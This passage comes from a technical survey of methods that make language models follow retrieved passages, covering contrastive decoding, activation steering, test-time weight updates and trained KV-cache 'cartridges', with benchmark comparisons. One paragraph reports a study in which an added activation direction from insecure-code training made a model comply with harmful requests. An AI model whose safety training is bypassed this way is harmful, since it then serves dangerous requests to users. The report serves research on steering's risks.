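The fraction in brackets measures how much the passage raised the token's probability. The adjustment therefore shifts probability toward tokens that the passage made more likely and away from tokens that the model would have produced anyway.

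Suppose a passage states that the capital of France is Lyon, and the model's only candidates for the next token are "Lyon" and "Paris". With *a* = 1:

| | Lyon | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the passage | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probability without the passage | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| First row squared, divided by the second | 16.00 | 0.36 |
| Adjusted probability | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The passage made "Lyon" 40 times more likely, so "Lyon" easily outscores "Paris", even though "Paris" was more likely in both runs. Any *a* above about 0.1 is enough to rank "Lyon" first.

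In this case the passage is wrong, so the method does harm. The same calculation would help if the passage were a new price list and the model had learned the old prices. The formula doesn't account for which source is right, so the method suits collections that a team trusts more than the model's memory.

Context-aware decoding can also spoil a correct answer when the passage and the model's memory agree. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Qwen3-8B. The model was asked how many games in a row the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team had won. The passage mentioned the team's "two longest winning streaks" and then gave the longest as 111 games. The model answered "111" with ordinary decoding but "two" with context-aware decoding.

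Suppose, as an invented example, that the passage raises the probability of "111" from 0.60 to 0.80 and that of "two" from 0.02 to 0.15. With *a* = 1, "two" ends up at 51% and "111" at 49%. The formula gives the largest boost to the token whose probability grew by the largest factor, and the probability of a correct answer can't grow by a large factor if it was already high without the passage. Lee and colleagues likewise found that context-aware decoding did more damage to supported answers that the model was also likely to give without the passage.

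### Adjusting less, or checking first

AdaCAD, an adaptive version, is meant to protect such answers by setting *a* separately for each token. It measures how far apart the two probability distributions are, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and uses this distance as *a*. In the Lyon example the distance is about 0.21, so "Lyon" gets 61% instead of 98%. In the basketball example it is about 0.15, and "111" keeps 78%.

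Accept or Repair, the method from Lee and colleagues, protects good answers by leaving them alone:

1. Generate an ordinary answer from the passage. If its words appear in the passage, return it.
2. Otherwise, ask the question again without the passage to find out what the model remembers.
3. Generate a replacement with context-aware decoding. Return it if its words appear in the passage and it doesn't repeat a remembered answer that the passage counts against.
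4. If that fails, try once more, this time contrasting the normal prompt with one that tells the model to ignore the passage.
5. If neither replacement passes, return the first one that doesn't repeat such a remembered answer, or else the original.

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Three question sets had ordinary passages, and two had passages with false answers. One of those two, NQ-Swap, pairs real search questions with Wikipedia passages in which the answer has been replaced with another name, date or number of the same type. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions and overlap with the expected answer on the rest. For the false passages, the expected answer is the one in the passage.

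| Method | False passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed, relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 60.3 | 74.7 | 1.00 |
| Stricter prompt | 62.5 | 74.6 | 1.03 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 1.18 |
| Accept or Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 1.71 |

Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on false passages but lost 2.1 on ordinary ones. AdaCAD avoided the loss, but its gain on false passages was less than half as large. Most deployed systems receive ordinary passages far more often than contradictory ones, so even a small loss on ordinary passages could outweigh a large gain on contradictory ones.

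The check in step 1 accounts for much of Accept or Repair's advantage. When Lee and colleagues combined the check with context-aware decoding as the only repair, the scores were 68.3 on false passages and 76.0 on ordinary ones. Adding the check therefore kept all of context-aware decoding's gain on false passages and turned its loss on ordinary passages into an improvement. On ordinary passages, context-aware decoding alone turned 12.2% of correct answers into errors, while the full Accept or Repair procedure did so for 4 of 24,639.

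The check relies on matching words, which limits it to short answers. It can also accept a wrong answer that appears in the passage, as "two" does in the basketball example. The check looks more reliable on NQ-Swap than it would be in practice, because NQ-Swap usually removes the remembered answer from the passage. A real notice might include both the old fee of £5 and the new fee of £6, so the outdated answer "£5" would pass.

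An entailment model did not solve this problem. On NQ-Swap, word matching flagged 99.5% of answers that repeated the original fact, while an entailment model set to flag the same total number of answers caught about 55% of them. This fits the earlier finding by Abbas and colleagues that small entailment models often miss changed dates and numbers.

Lee and colleagues also tested a variant that replaces both repairs with a second attempt under a stricter prompt. It scored 67.9 on false passages, about the same as context-aware decoding, and 75.8 on ordinary passages, where it did better than context-aware decoding. For short written answers, the variant needs no access to token probabilities, so customers of hosted models could use it. For multiple-choice questions, the procedure blocks the letter of a remembered answer, but a text-only system could instead reject that answer and ask again.

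### Conflicts between documents

Context-aware decoding treats all the passages as one block, so it can't choose between an old handbook and a new bulletin. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare the documents with one another instead. Their method first shows the model each document alone and asks whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes" is the document's first confidence score. At each token, the method also measures how sharply the model favours one continuation when given that document, which provides a second score. It adds the two, each between 0 and 1, and applies this rule:

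adjusted score = score with all documents + *m* × (score with the highest-rated document − score with the lowest-rated document)

*m* is the gap between the two documents' confidence totals. If the bulletin gets 1.7 and an irrelevant memo gets 0.9, *m* is 0.8. If the documents get similar totals, *m* is near zero and the method changes almost nothing.

Li and colleagues tested the new method on 568 questions about invented company facts, which a model could not have learned in training. Each question came with one correct document and others that were wrong, outdated or irrelevant. With five documents, Qwen3.5-9B answered 17.8% of the questions correctly under both ordinary and context-aware decoding, and 21.5% with the new method. With ten documents, it answered 10.6% correctly with ordinary decoding and 13.0% with the new method. On four public question sets, the gains for this model were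 only about 0.5 to 1.2 points.

Even in the best of these cases, nearly four in five answers were wrong. One likely reason is that an outdated document can answer a question just as clearly as a current one. In this test, only the date on each document showed its age, and the confidence scores come from reading documents one at a time, so they can't reflect a comparison of dates. A team that knows which documents are current would probably do better to remove the old ones before generation.

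The method also takes a lot of compute. With five documents, the model has to run six times for each new token, once with all the documents and once for each document.

### Slower answers and gains that reverse

Santosh and colleagues timed context-aware decoding at 1.75 times normal inference time on questions about contracts and 1.71 times on questions about European human rights judgments. AdaCAD took about as long. Chen, Wang and Hu (2026), in *SFAD*, measured 2.0 times for context-aware decoding with Qwen3-14B. Lee and colleagues counted only 1.18 times as many tokens in their comparison because the second prompt leaves out the passage, but the model still has to make a second pass for every token it generates.

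Whether this extra time improves the answers depends on the task. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of summaries. They scored the questions by the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference, and the summaries by how well the source supports them.

| Task | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | AdaCAD | SFAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
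| TriviaQA (questions) | 53.87 | 41.43 | 82.11 | 85.12 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 41.77 | 39.51 | 45.63 | 52.19 |
| PopQA (questions) | 78.21 | 71.29 | 77.39 | 86.39 |
| XSum (summaries) | 72.86 | 84.34 | 85.81 | 87.37 |
| TofuEval (summaries) | 59.84 | 83.23 | 85.07 | 87.53 |

Context-aware decoding made the summaries much better supported but lowered all three question scores. The question scores also fell for Llama-3.1-8B, from 49.23 to 37.82 on TriviaQA. AdaCAD's 28-point rise on TriviaQA is surprisingly large for a milder version of the same method. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so some of these changes may come from phrasing rather than knowledge.

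Other tests rank the two methods differently. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that AdaCAD did worse than context-aware decoding on most measures of summary quality. With Llama-3-8B on news articles, for example, overlap with the reference summaries was 35.92 for context-aware decoding and 21.80 for AdaCAD. On NQ-Swap with Llama-2-13B, AdaCAD was much more accurate (74.21% against 44.91%), whereas Lee and colleagues found context-aware decoding slightly ahead on the same dataset. The studies used different models, prompts and settings, so a team can't rely on any of these rankings for its own system.

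Zhang and colleagues also propose a simpler method that adds a bonus to the score of every token that appears in the passage. In the Lyon example, a bonus of 2 for "Lyon" would raise its probability from 40% to 83%. The basic version doesn't need a second run of the model, but it can't help the model choose between two candidates that both appear in the passage, such as "111" and "two". With Mistral-7B, it scored higher than context-aware decoding on questions where the passage agreed with the model's memory (56.6% against 48.2%), but lower on NQ-Swap (36.1% against 50.1%).

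### Copying from the source, or using a second model

Context-aware decoding works less well for long answers. Santosh and colleagues scored how well the passages supported legal answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Context-aware decoding raised the score from 76.3 to 79.6 on short contract questions but lowered it from 74.0 to 66.4 on long legal analyses.

Their own method, CoCoLex, encourages the model to copy. At each token, it looks for places in the passages where the model's activations resembled the current ones, and notes which tokens came next. It then mixes these tokens into the model's distribution:

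final probability = *λ* × model's probability + (1 − *λ*) × copying probability

The weight *λ* on the model's own prediction is close to 1 when the model gives one token a very high probability. It falls as the probabilities spread out, but never below 0.37. CoCoLex scored 81.0 on the contract questions and 79.5 on the legal analysis, and took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding.

Copied text naturally scores well on automatic measures of support, as ALCE's experiment with returning a whole passage showed. A legal expert's ratings of answers to 25 questions on human rights law give some reassurance. On a scale of 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the passages, CoCoLex averaged 4.44, ordinary decoding 4.24 and AdaCAD 3.84. The sample is small, and copying suits law better than fields where readers want a plain explanation.

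SFAD, the method from Chen and colleagues, avoids the extra time by building on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them together instead of generating them one by one. Chen and colleagues first trained the small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to prefer answers that follow the passage, using about 36,000 pairs of answers. During generation, SFAD compares the two models' predictions. If they differ sharply and the small model is confident, SFAD raises the large model's scores for the tokens that the small model favours. Otherwise, normal speculative decoding continues.

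SFAD had the highest score in every row of the table above and took 0.78 to 0.85 times as long as ordinary decoding. The speed-up was larger in a separate test of 200 examples, where SFAD was 2.48 times as fast per token, so a team should time it on its own workload. Ordinary speculative decoding was 2.18 times as fast in that test, so most of the speed-up there came from speculative decoding rather than from following passages.

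The large model stays frozen, but the method still requires training and depends on the small model being right about the passage. The 200 examples came from a collection that also supplied a third of the training data, although Chen and colleagues did not train on the examples themselves. Documents from another field would be a harder test, and the researchers acknowledge that the threshold for intervening may need adjusting for them.

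### Steering activations towards the passage

Activation steering acts earlier in the calculation. It adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the model's activations at one layer, which is one step in the stack of calculations. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction that shifts a model between its passage and its memory. They build it in four steps:

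1. **Write pairs of prompts.** One prompt is a question alone, such as "What is the capital of France?" The other puts a false statement first: "The capital of France is Lyon." Keep only questions that the model reliably answers correctly alone and incorrectly after the false statement.
2. **Choose a layer.** Record the activations at the last token of each prompt and average them separately for the two kinds of prompt. Pick the layer where the two averages point in the most different directions, leaving out the final layer.
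3. **Subtract.** At that layer, take the average for questions alone minus the average for questions with false statements. The result is the direction *v*.
4. **Steer.** For a new prompt, replace the activations *h* at its last token with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* pushes the model towards its memory, and a negative one towards the passage.

If each layer's list had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for questions alone and (1, 2) for questions with false statements. The direction is the first average minus the second, or (2, −1). If a new prompt produces (1.5, 1.8), steering with *α* = −0.5 changes this to (0.5, 2.3), which is further from the average for answering from memory. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each list has 4,096 numbers, and the method changes them at layer 10 of 32.

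Lou and colleagues describe the signs this way in their method, but in an appendix they attribute corrected answers on complex tasks to positive values of *α*. Anyone reproducing the work should first check the sign on a few known conflicts.

Finding the direction requires no training, and using it adds almost no response time. But each model needs its own direction and strength. Lou and colleagues chose these using NQ-Swap, then applied the same settings to seven other tests. All figures below are percentages.

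| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | Llama-3.1-8B, steered | Qwen3-8B, unsteered | Qwen3-8B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (false passages) | 49.4 | 55.5 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
| RGB (false retrieved passages) | 62.0 | 82.0 | 72.0 | 79.0 |
| CRAG (retrieved web pages) | 23.7 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| LoCoMo (long conversations) | 8.5 | 13.2 | 9.8 | 13.1 |
| LoCoMo-Plus (long conversations) | 32.7 | 36.7 | 28.2 | 45.4 |
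| LongMemEval (long conversations) | 43.2 | 45.4 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
| IFEval (following rules) | 33.6 | 35.0 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| FollowBench (following rules) | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 18.3 |

On NQ-Swap, this steering method increased the share of answers that contained the passage's version of the fact and not the remembered one. The gain was 6 points for Llama, 13 for Gemma-2-9B, 14 for Mistral-7B and 19 for Qwen. Two earlier methods did slightly better than this one on Llama, at 56.8% and 57.2%. Stronger evidence in the prompt had a larger effect than steering. At the highest of four levels of evidence, Llama followed the passage 73.5% of the time without steering and 74.8% with it.

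The gains transferred to all seven other tests for all four models. But Llama's largest gain came on RGB, which gives credit for repeating a false answer from the passages. That is appropriate for measuring context adherence, but a live system that did the same would repeat errors like the BBC journalist's invented hot-dog contest. CRAG is closer to ordinary web search, and gains on it were 1 to 3 points. Llama's gain on CRAG amounts to about ten more correct answers on 500 questions.

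Lou and colleagues also built directions from passages that agreed with the model or were unrelated to the question. These directions were close to the original (a cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction) and often had the same effect, but weaker. The original direction may therefore partly capture the presence of a passage rather than a conflict between the passage and the model.

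### What steering can damage

Steering too strongly can stop a model from producing a usable answer. Lou and colleagues tested the Llama direction at several strengths on four more sets of questions and reported the number of valid outputs for each test. On ParaConflict, the chosen strength gave 98.8% adherence, but only 1,292 of 1,711 outputs were valid, so the percentage must exclude invalid outputs. The last column below counts them as failures.

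| Question set | Unsteered | Steered, valid outputs only | Steered, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 81.8% | 98.8% | 74.6% |
| MacNoise | 27.3% | 43.8% | 29.5% |
| MemoTrap | 30.1% | 58.0% | 53.1% |
| CounterFact | 60.8% | 63.0% | 58.5% |

On this count, steering clearly helped on only one of the four sets and worsened results on two. Lou and colleagues define their main NQ-Swap rates over all questions, so the problem doesn't necessarily affect those rates. A team could limit the damage by detecting invalid outputs and rerunning those questions without steering.

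Steering towards the passage also affects questions that have no conflict. When Lou and colleagues applied it without a passage to questions the model had previously answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to between 85.5% and 91.7%. A passage that agrees with the model might prevent some of these errors, but they did not test this.

Broader studies of steering have found discouraging side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering, prompting and fine-tuning methods on two Gemma-2 models. It measured how strongly each method made a model express a chosen concept, and how the method affected the model's fluency, knowledge, reasoning, safety and other abilities. Any form of activation steering that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also did more overall damage.

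Subtracting averages, the approach that Lou and colleagues use, did poorly in tests by Yang and colleagues, whose team includes Lou. On Gemma-2-2B with English prompts, it raised expression of the concept by 0.31 on a two-point scale and lowered fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised expression by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. The tests did not cover steering towards a passage, which may be less disruptive than introducing a new concept. A team should still compare steering with a stricter prompt before adopting steering.

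A strength chosen on one set of questions should also be confirmed on another. Raj (2026) did this in *How Far Can You Steer?* with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, such as flattery and refusal. For each one, Raj picked the strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three general tests within a limit, then repeated the measurements on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5% of the chosen settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% at 3 points.

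Some settings may have failed the tighter limit because of sampling error. Raj required the pessimistic end of the margin of error to stay within the limit, and with only 1,172 to 1,500 questions per test, that margin is wide enough that a harmless setting could fail. Settings that passed could still damage abilities the three tests don't cover, so a team should also test the tasks its users rely on.

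Steering also needs separate safety testing. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3.5-27B comply with a wide range of harmful requests by adding a direction that came from training on insecure code. This shows that one added direction can undo safety training well beyond the subject it came from. It doesn't imply that steering towards a passage is unsafe, because the direction in this study had a harmful origin.

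### Following a passage is not the same as citing it

None of the experiments in this section that tested how well models follow passages measured citation recall or precision. Most checked whether a short answer matched the passage, or scored how well a source supported the text as a whole. A model that takes a fact from passage 2 but cites passage 4 can still get a perfect score on these measures.

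Steering may have little effect on this kind of error. Lou and colleagues change the activations once, at the end of the prompt, but a citation marker may come many tokens later. Van Dort and Heuss's work on Llama-3.1-8B also suggested that the decision to cite can run in parallel with producing the answer. If so, steering the model towards the passage's facts would not necessarily improve its choice of source.

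Context-aware decoding might distort citations. Suppose that at the end of a sentence the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to a marker for passage 2, 0.10 to a marker for passage 4, and 0.60 to ending the sentence without a citation. Without any passages in the prompt, each marker might have a probability of only 0.001. With *a* = 1, the adjusted probabilities are about 90% for passage 2, 10% for passage 4 and less than 1% for no citation. The model would then add a citation to almost every sentence, including sentences that no passage supports. One precaution is to apply the adjustment only to the words of the answer and decode the markers as usual. This is easy where software already tracks which part of a citation the model is writing, as FullCite's constrained decoding does.

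A team that tries these methods should therefore rerun its full set of measurements with correct, incorrect and irrelevant passages. If a test uses only false passages, a model can score well by basing its answers on whatever passage it is given.

Customers of hosted models generally can't use most of these methods, because they can't change the token scores or activations. Most of the published results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model that Lee and colleagues tested, averaged 68.9 over false and ordinary passages with either ordinary or context-aware decoding, and 73.4 with the stricter prompt, which any customer can write.

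## Updating weights for one query or storing a corpus in a trained cache

Unlike adjusted decoding and steering, some methods update a copy of the model's weights for a single query. The stored model stays frozen, but the copy that answers differs from the model the team tested. Other methods train a compact memory of the documents in advance, and the model loads it in place of the text.

### Training on the retrieved passages

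TTARAG, the method from Sun and colleagues, handles each question in four steps:

1. Restore the original weights and discard passages that are too short.
2. Split each passage at its first punctuation mark, or in the middle if it has none.
3. Train the model to predict each passage's ending from the question and the passage's beginning.
4. Answer the question with the passages in the prompt, as usual.

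Suppose an employee asks how long they can keep a laptop, and the search returns "Laptop loans last 14 days, and staff may renew a loan once." The beginning is "Laptop loans last 14 days," and the ending is "and staff may renew a loan once." Training reduces this quantity, summed over the passages:

loss = − Σᵢ log *P*(endingᵢ | beginningᵢ, question; *θ*)

If the model gives a passage's ending a probability of 1%, that passage adds 4.6 to the loss. Raising the probability to 5% cuts this to 3.0. Sun and colleagues trained on three passages per question and combined them two at a time, so each question led to only one or two updates.

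In the laptop example, the model never has to predict "14 days", because that fact is in the beginning. The update may therefore teach the model fewer facts than the word "training" suggests. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that the update aligns the model with the language of the field and the way its documents connect ideas.

The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. BioASQ and PubMedQA are biomedical, and CRAG covers finance, sport, music, films and general ("open") questions.

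| Questions | Passages only | Step-by-step prompt | Worked examples | TTARAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (500) | 55.6 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 75.0 |
| PubMedQA (1,000) | 46.6 | 50.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| CRAG, all (2,706) | 29.8 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 31.9 |
| CRAG, finance (661) | 17.4 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 20.1 |
| CRAG, open (542) | 42.4 | 45.8 | 40.4 | 41.5 |

The gain on BioASQ is 97 more correct answers, far too many to be chance. On CRAG, TTARAG beat the step-by-step prompt by about eight answers out of 2,706, which could easily be chance. The loss of about five answers on open questions could easily be chance too.

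The paper doesn't explain why the gains are so uneven, so the explanations here are conjecture. One is that the update changes the form of the answer. PubMedQA answers must be "yes", "no" or "maybe", and BioASQ includes yes/no questions. The score of an older model, ChatGLM3-6B, rose from 19.8% to 44.8% on PubMedQA. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, so the original model probably often gave none of them. However, worked examples should also teach the form of an answer, and they lowered Llama's score on BioASQ.

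The amount of training text may matter too. The CRAG passages were single sentences from web pages, while the medical passages came from abstracts and articles and probably had much longer endings. CRAG's search also returned the answer in its top five pages only about 69% of the time. Scoring yes/no questions separately, and separating questions by whether the passages contain the answer, would help test these explanations.

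On one A100 GPU, the average time per question rose from 0.36 to 2.45 seconds. The step-by-step prompt took 4.32 seconds because the model had to write out its reasoning. Training on one passage took 1.75 seconds and training on five took 2.60, so the first passage accounts for much of the time.

Sun and colleagues measured the correctness of answers but did not evaluate citations. TTARAG keeps the passages in the prompt, so the model can still cite them, but after training it can draw a fact from either the prompt or its updated weights. It could cite passage 2 for something it learned while training on passage 4. A test that changes a date in the passages should therefore make the change before training. Repeating the test with the date changed only in the prompt would show whether the temporary weights override the text.

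### Why training on one prompt can go wrong

Ordinary training averages over thousands of examples, which cancels out many of their quirks. An update from one prompt has no such protection. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, give an approximation for a small update:

change in the log-probability of the correct answer ≈ *η* × (*g*ₚ · *g*ₐ)

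Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. *g*ₚ is the direction in which changing the weights makes the prompt more likely, and *g*ₐ is the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. For a model with two weights, suppose *g*ₚ is (2, 1). If *g*ₐ is (1, −1), the dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, and training on the prompt makes the correct answer more likely. If *g*ₐ is (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 + 1 = −1, and the same training makes it less likely. Nobody can check the sign in use, because calculating *g*ₐ requires the correct answer.

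Large steps also cause trouble because the approximation no longer holds. Xu, Chen and Yin tested a fixed learning rate on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a mixed set of questions and instructions. The average loss per answer token was 2.21 before training, 2.19 after one step, 5.85 after two and 11.50 after five. Choosing at random from Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.8, so five steps had almost destroyed the model's ability to predict an answer. The overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell from 0.2327 to 0.0029. The same learning rate barely affected Qwen3-32B, whose loss went from 2.18 to 2.17.

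This fixed learning rate of 0.05 was at least 5,000 times the rates that worked best for TTARAG, though the two methods may not train the same weights. TTARAG beat ordinary RAG at almost every setting Sun and colleagues tried. The collapse is a reason to test the learning rate on each model, but it doesn't show that TTARAG is unstable.

Xu, Chen and Yin address this with a small network that chooses a separate learning rate for each layer and step. It raised the Llama model's overlap score to 0.2733 after five steps. The method worked best when the prompt contained the answer, which is encouraging for RAG. On SQuAD, where each question comes with a passage, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 0.772 to 0.831. On NQ-Open, which has no passages, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 0.277 to 0.251. But Xu, Chen and Yin trained the network on about 30,000 examples with correct answers for each pairing of model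 and dataset, and a team with that many answers could fine-tune the model instead. They also acknowledge that the network may not transfer to very different tasks.

### Training on a batch of questions

SyTTA, introduced by Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) in *You only need 4 extra tokens*, is designed to adapt a model to a batch of questions from one field, such as farming, without reference answers or documents. It trains the model to assign higher probability to the text of the questions and to make less uncertain predictions for the first few tokens of its answers. A third term in the loss penalises predictions that move too far from the original model's.

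That penalty guards against a model becoming more certain by repeating the same word. Two earlier methods that trained only for certainty often collapsed. On four specialist question sets, Llama-3.1-8B's average overlap with reference answers was 16.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. One of the earlier methods cut it to 4.7, while SyTTA raised it to 26.4 using four answer tokens per question.

The paper's abstract reports a gain of over 120% for Qwen2.5-7B on farming questions with four extra tokens, but its results table shows a gain of at most 106% with four tokens (from 9.43 to 19.40). The gain above 120% came with 16 tokens. The scores measure wording shared with the reference answers, so part of the gain may come from matching their length or style more closely. Xu, Yao and colleagues did not test retrieval or citations.

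SyTTA restores the original model when the field changes, but not between questions in a batch, so one user's answer can depend on what other users asked. An auditor would need the whole batch to reproduce that answer.

Resetting the model is easier when training changes only a small add-on. Xu, Chen and Yin, like SyTTA's developers, use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each large table of weights fixed and adds the product of two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, two thin tables of width 4 contain 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Software can discard the thin tables after the answer. *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction* (2025) trains only a single list of numbers, which it adds at the model's final layer and sets to zero at the start of each task.

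Whichever part changes, the software must also clear the optimizer's running averages, which would otherwise carry information from one question to the next. A simple way to test the reset is to ask a question with the original weights, run several adapted queries, reset, and ask the same question again. If the software always picks the most probable token, the two answers should match on the same hardware.

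### A trained memory for each corpus

When many people ask about the same documents, training for every question repeats a lot of work. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) instead trains once per corpus. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a replacement for the key–value (KV) cache, which holds the intermediate numbers that a model saves for each token it reads and reuses when processing later tokens. The cache grows with the text. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 GB of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text.

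A cartridge is a much smaller cache that imitates the full one. Building it takes three steps:

1. Give the model a chunk of the corpus, 512 to 4,096 tokens long, and have it write a question or request about the chunk and then a response.
2. Record the probabilities the model gives to each next token while it can see the chunk.
3. Remove the chunk, attach the cartridge, and adjust the cartridge's numbers until the model gives similar probabilities.

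The invented conversations are essential. A cartridge trained to reproduce the raw text memorised it almost perfectly but handled other kinds of question badly.

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that cartridges matched the quality of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory on average, which allowed 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory reduction ranged from about 10 times on patient records to 100 times on research papers. Training a cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 30 minutes per corpus on eight H100 GPUs, or about four GPU-hours.

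Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, got worse results with the same training method. On the same benchmark of patient records, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 78% of questions correctly with the full text and 55% with a cartridge. The best cartridge still scored 11.4 points below the full text and was hardly smaller than the original cache. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, since Eyuboglu and colleagues found that cartridges kept improving with more training. A team can't assume that a cartridge will match the full text on the team's own documents.

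How much a document can shrink depends on its content. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one cartridge per document for Qwen3-8B. The table gives the cartridges' scores, out of 100, when the software loaded the right document.

| Documents | None | Full text | Cartridge, 2× smaller | 20× smaller | 100× smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
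| Stories and articles | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| Financial reports with tables | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 |
| Technical support notes | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |

100-fold compression did not lower the score on support notes, but it cut the score on financial reports by about two-thirds. Answering from those reports requires exact figures from tables, and readers are most likely to check those figures.

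A cartridge can also interfere with answers to questions unrelated to its corpus. *Cartridges++* (2026) calls this "off-context derailment" and tries two remedies: mixing general instructions into the training data, and using a router to separate questions about the corpus from other questions.

### Turning documents into weight add-ons

*Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) stores each document as a LoRA add-on instead of a cache. A language model rewrites the document in several ways and writes questions and answers about it. Training on this material produces the add-on. For each question, the system finds the relevant documents, merges their add-ons into the model and answers without putting their text in the prompt. It then restores the original weights for the next query, as the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes.

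Training an add-on for every document is slow, so other systems train a second network to convert documents into add-ons on demand. The network in *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) takes a whole document as input and outputs the LoRA weights directly. This saves storage and preparation, but *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) found generated add-ons less effective than individually trained ones.

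Eyuboglu and colleagues compared cartridges with LoRA add-ons, which they trained with their own recipe. As the add-on grew from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With cartridges of up to a similar size, it fell only to 54.3%. At about 0.6 GB, the cartridge also did better on questions about the corpus. For a corpus this large, a cartridge looks safer than a LoRA add-on, although small add-ons for single documents may do less damage.

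### Pointing back to a source

Neither a cartridge nor an add-on contains labelled passages to cite. If each document has its own cartridge or add-on, the software can at least identify which documents it loaded. Hardalov and colleagues run an ordinary text search, find the document each result came from, and load the matching cartridges. On patient records, this method matched the best accuracy of ordinary RAG, 75.4%, with 2,673 prompt tokens instead of 9,860. On technical support notes, ordinary RAG scored slightly higher (73.2 against 71.0), probably because the answers had to reproduce exact wording.

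When ten documents are loaded, it is unclear which one supplied an answer, but a team can test a document by removing its cartridge and asking again. When Hardalov and colleagues loaded random subsets of patient records, accuracy was 78% to 87% on questions whose record was present and 27% to 31% on the others. The answers therefore depended on the right record being loaded, which is evidence of source use at the level of whole documents.

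To cite a passage, the system has to go back to the text. It can finish the answer, then search the loaded document for a supporting passage and check the support with an entailment model, but citations found this way are always post-rationalized. Or it can load the add-ons and also put the passages in the prompt, which *FCPRAG* (2026) calls "Combine". The model can then cite normally, but the prompt is as long as before, and the double-route problem from TTARAG applies again. None of these studies measured citation recall or precision.

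The date-changing test also becomes expensive, because each edit to a document means training its cartridge again.

### Many users and changing documents

Servers normally answer many questions at once with a single set of weights. TTARAG needs different weights for each question, so users must either wait for earlier questions to finish or get separate copies of the model, each about 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at the usual precision. Cartridges fit existing servers much better because many users can share one, and the software can load it like the saved cache of an ordinary prompt, whereas LoRA add-ons require special serving software.

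Cartridges take up a lot of disk space. Hardalov and colleagues report about 141 MB per 1,000 tokens of cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model. A cartridge with one-twentieth as many tokens as an 11,700-token patient record needs roughly 82 MB, so 10,000 such records would need more than 0.8 terabytes. The text itself would fit in about half a gigabyte. Cartridges work only with the model that trained them, so moving to a newer model requires rebuilding them all.

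Combining cartridges is harder than combining passages. Eyuboglu and colleagues successfully combined pairs of separately trained cartridges, but when Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 at once, accuracy fell to 26.0% on five-option questions. Training the cartridges together, so that the model learned to ignore irrelevant ones, raised this to 77.8%. Shepard traced part of the problem to each cartridge having its own start-of-text marker, when a model's input normally has only one. With eight cartridges, deleting the extra markers cut the loss in accuracy from 26 points to 12.5.

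Shepard also measured the cost of keeping one cartridge up to date as new patient records arrived. The table shows the 13th update and the accuracy on questions about all 14 records.

| Method | GPU-hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 35.0% |
| Train on the new record only | 0.34 | 37.5% |
| Add half of the earlier training data | 2.62 | 51.8% |
| Add all of the earlier training data | 5.35 | 52.5% |
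| Train again from scratch | 5.03 | 46.4% |

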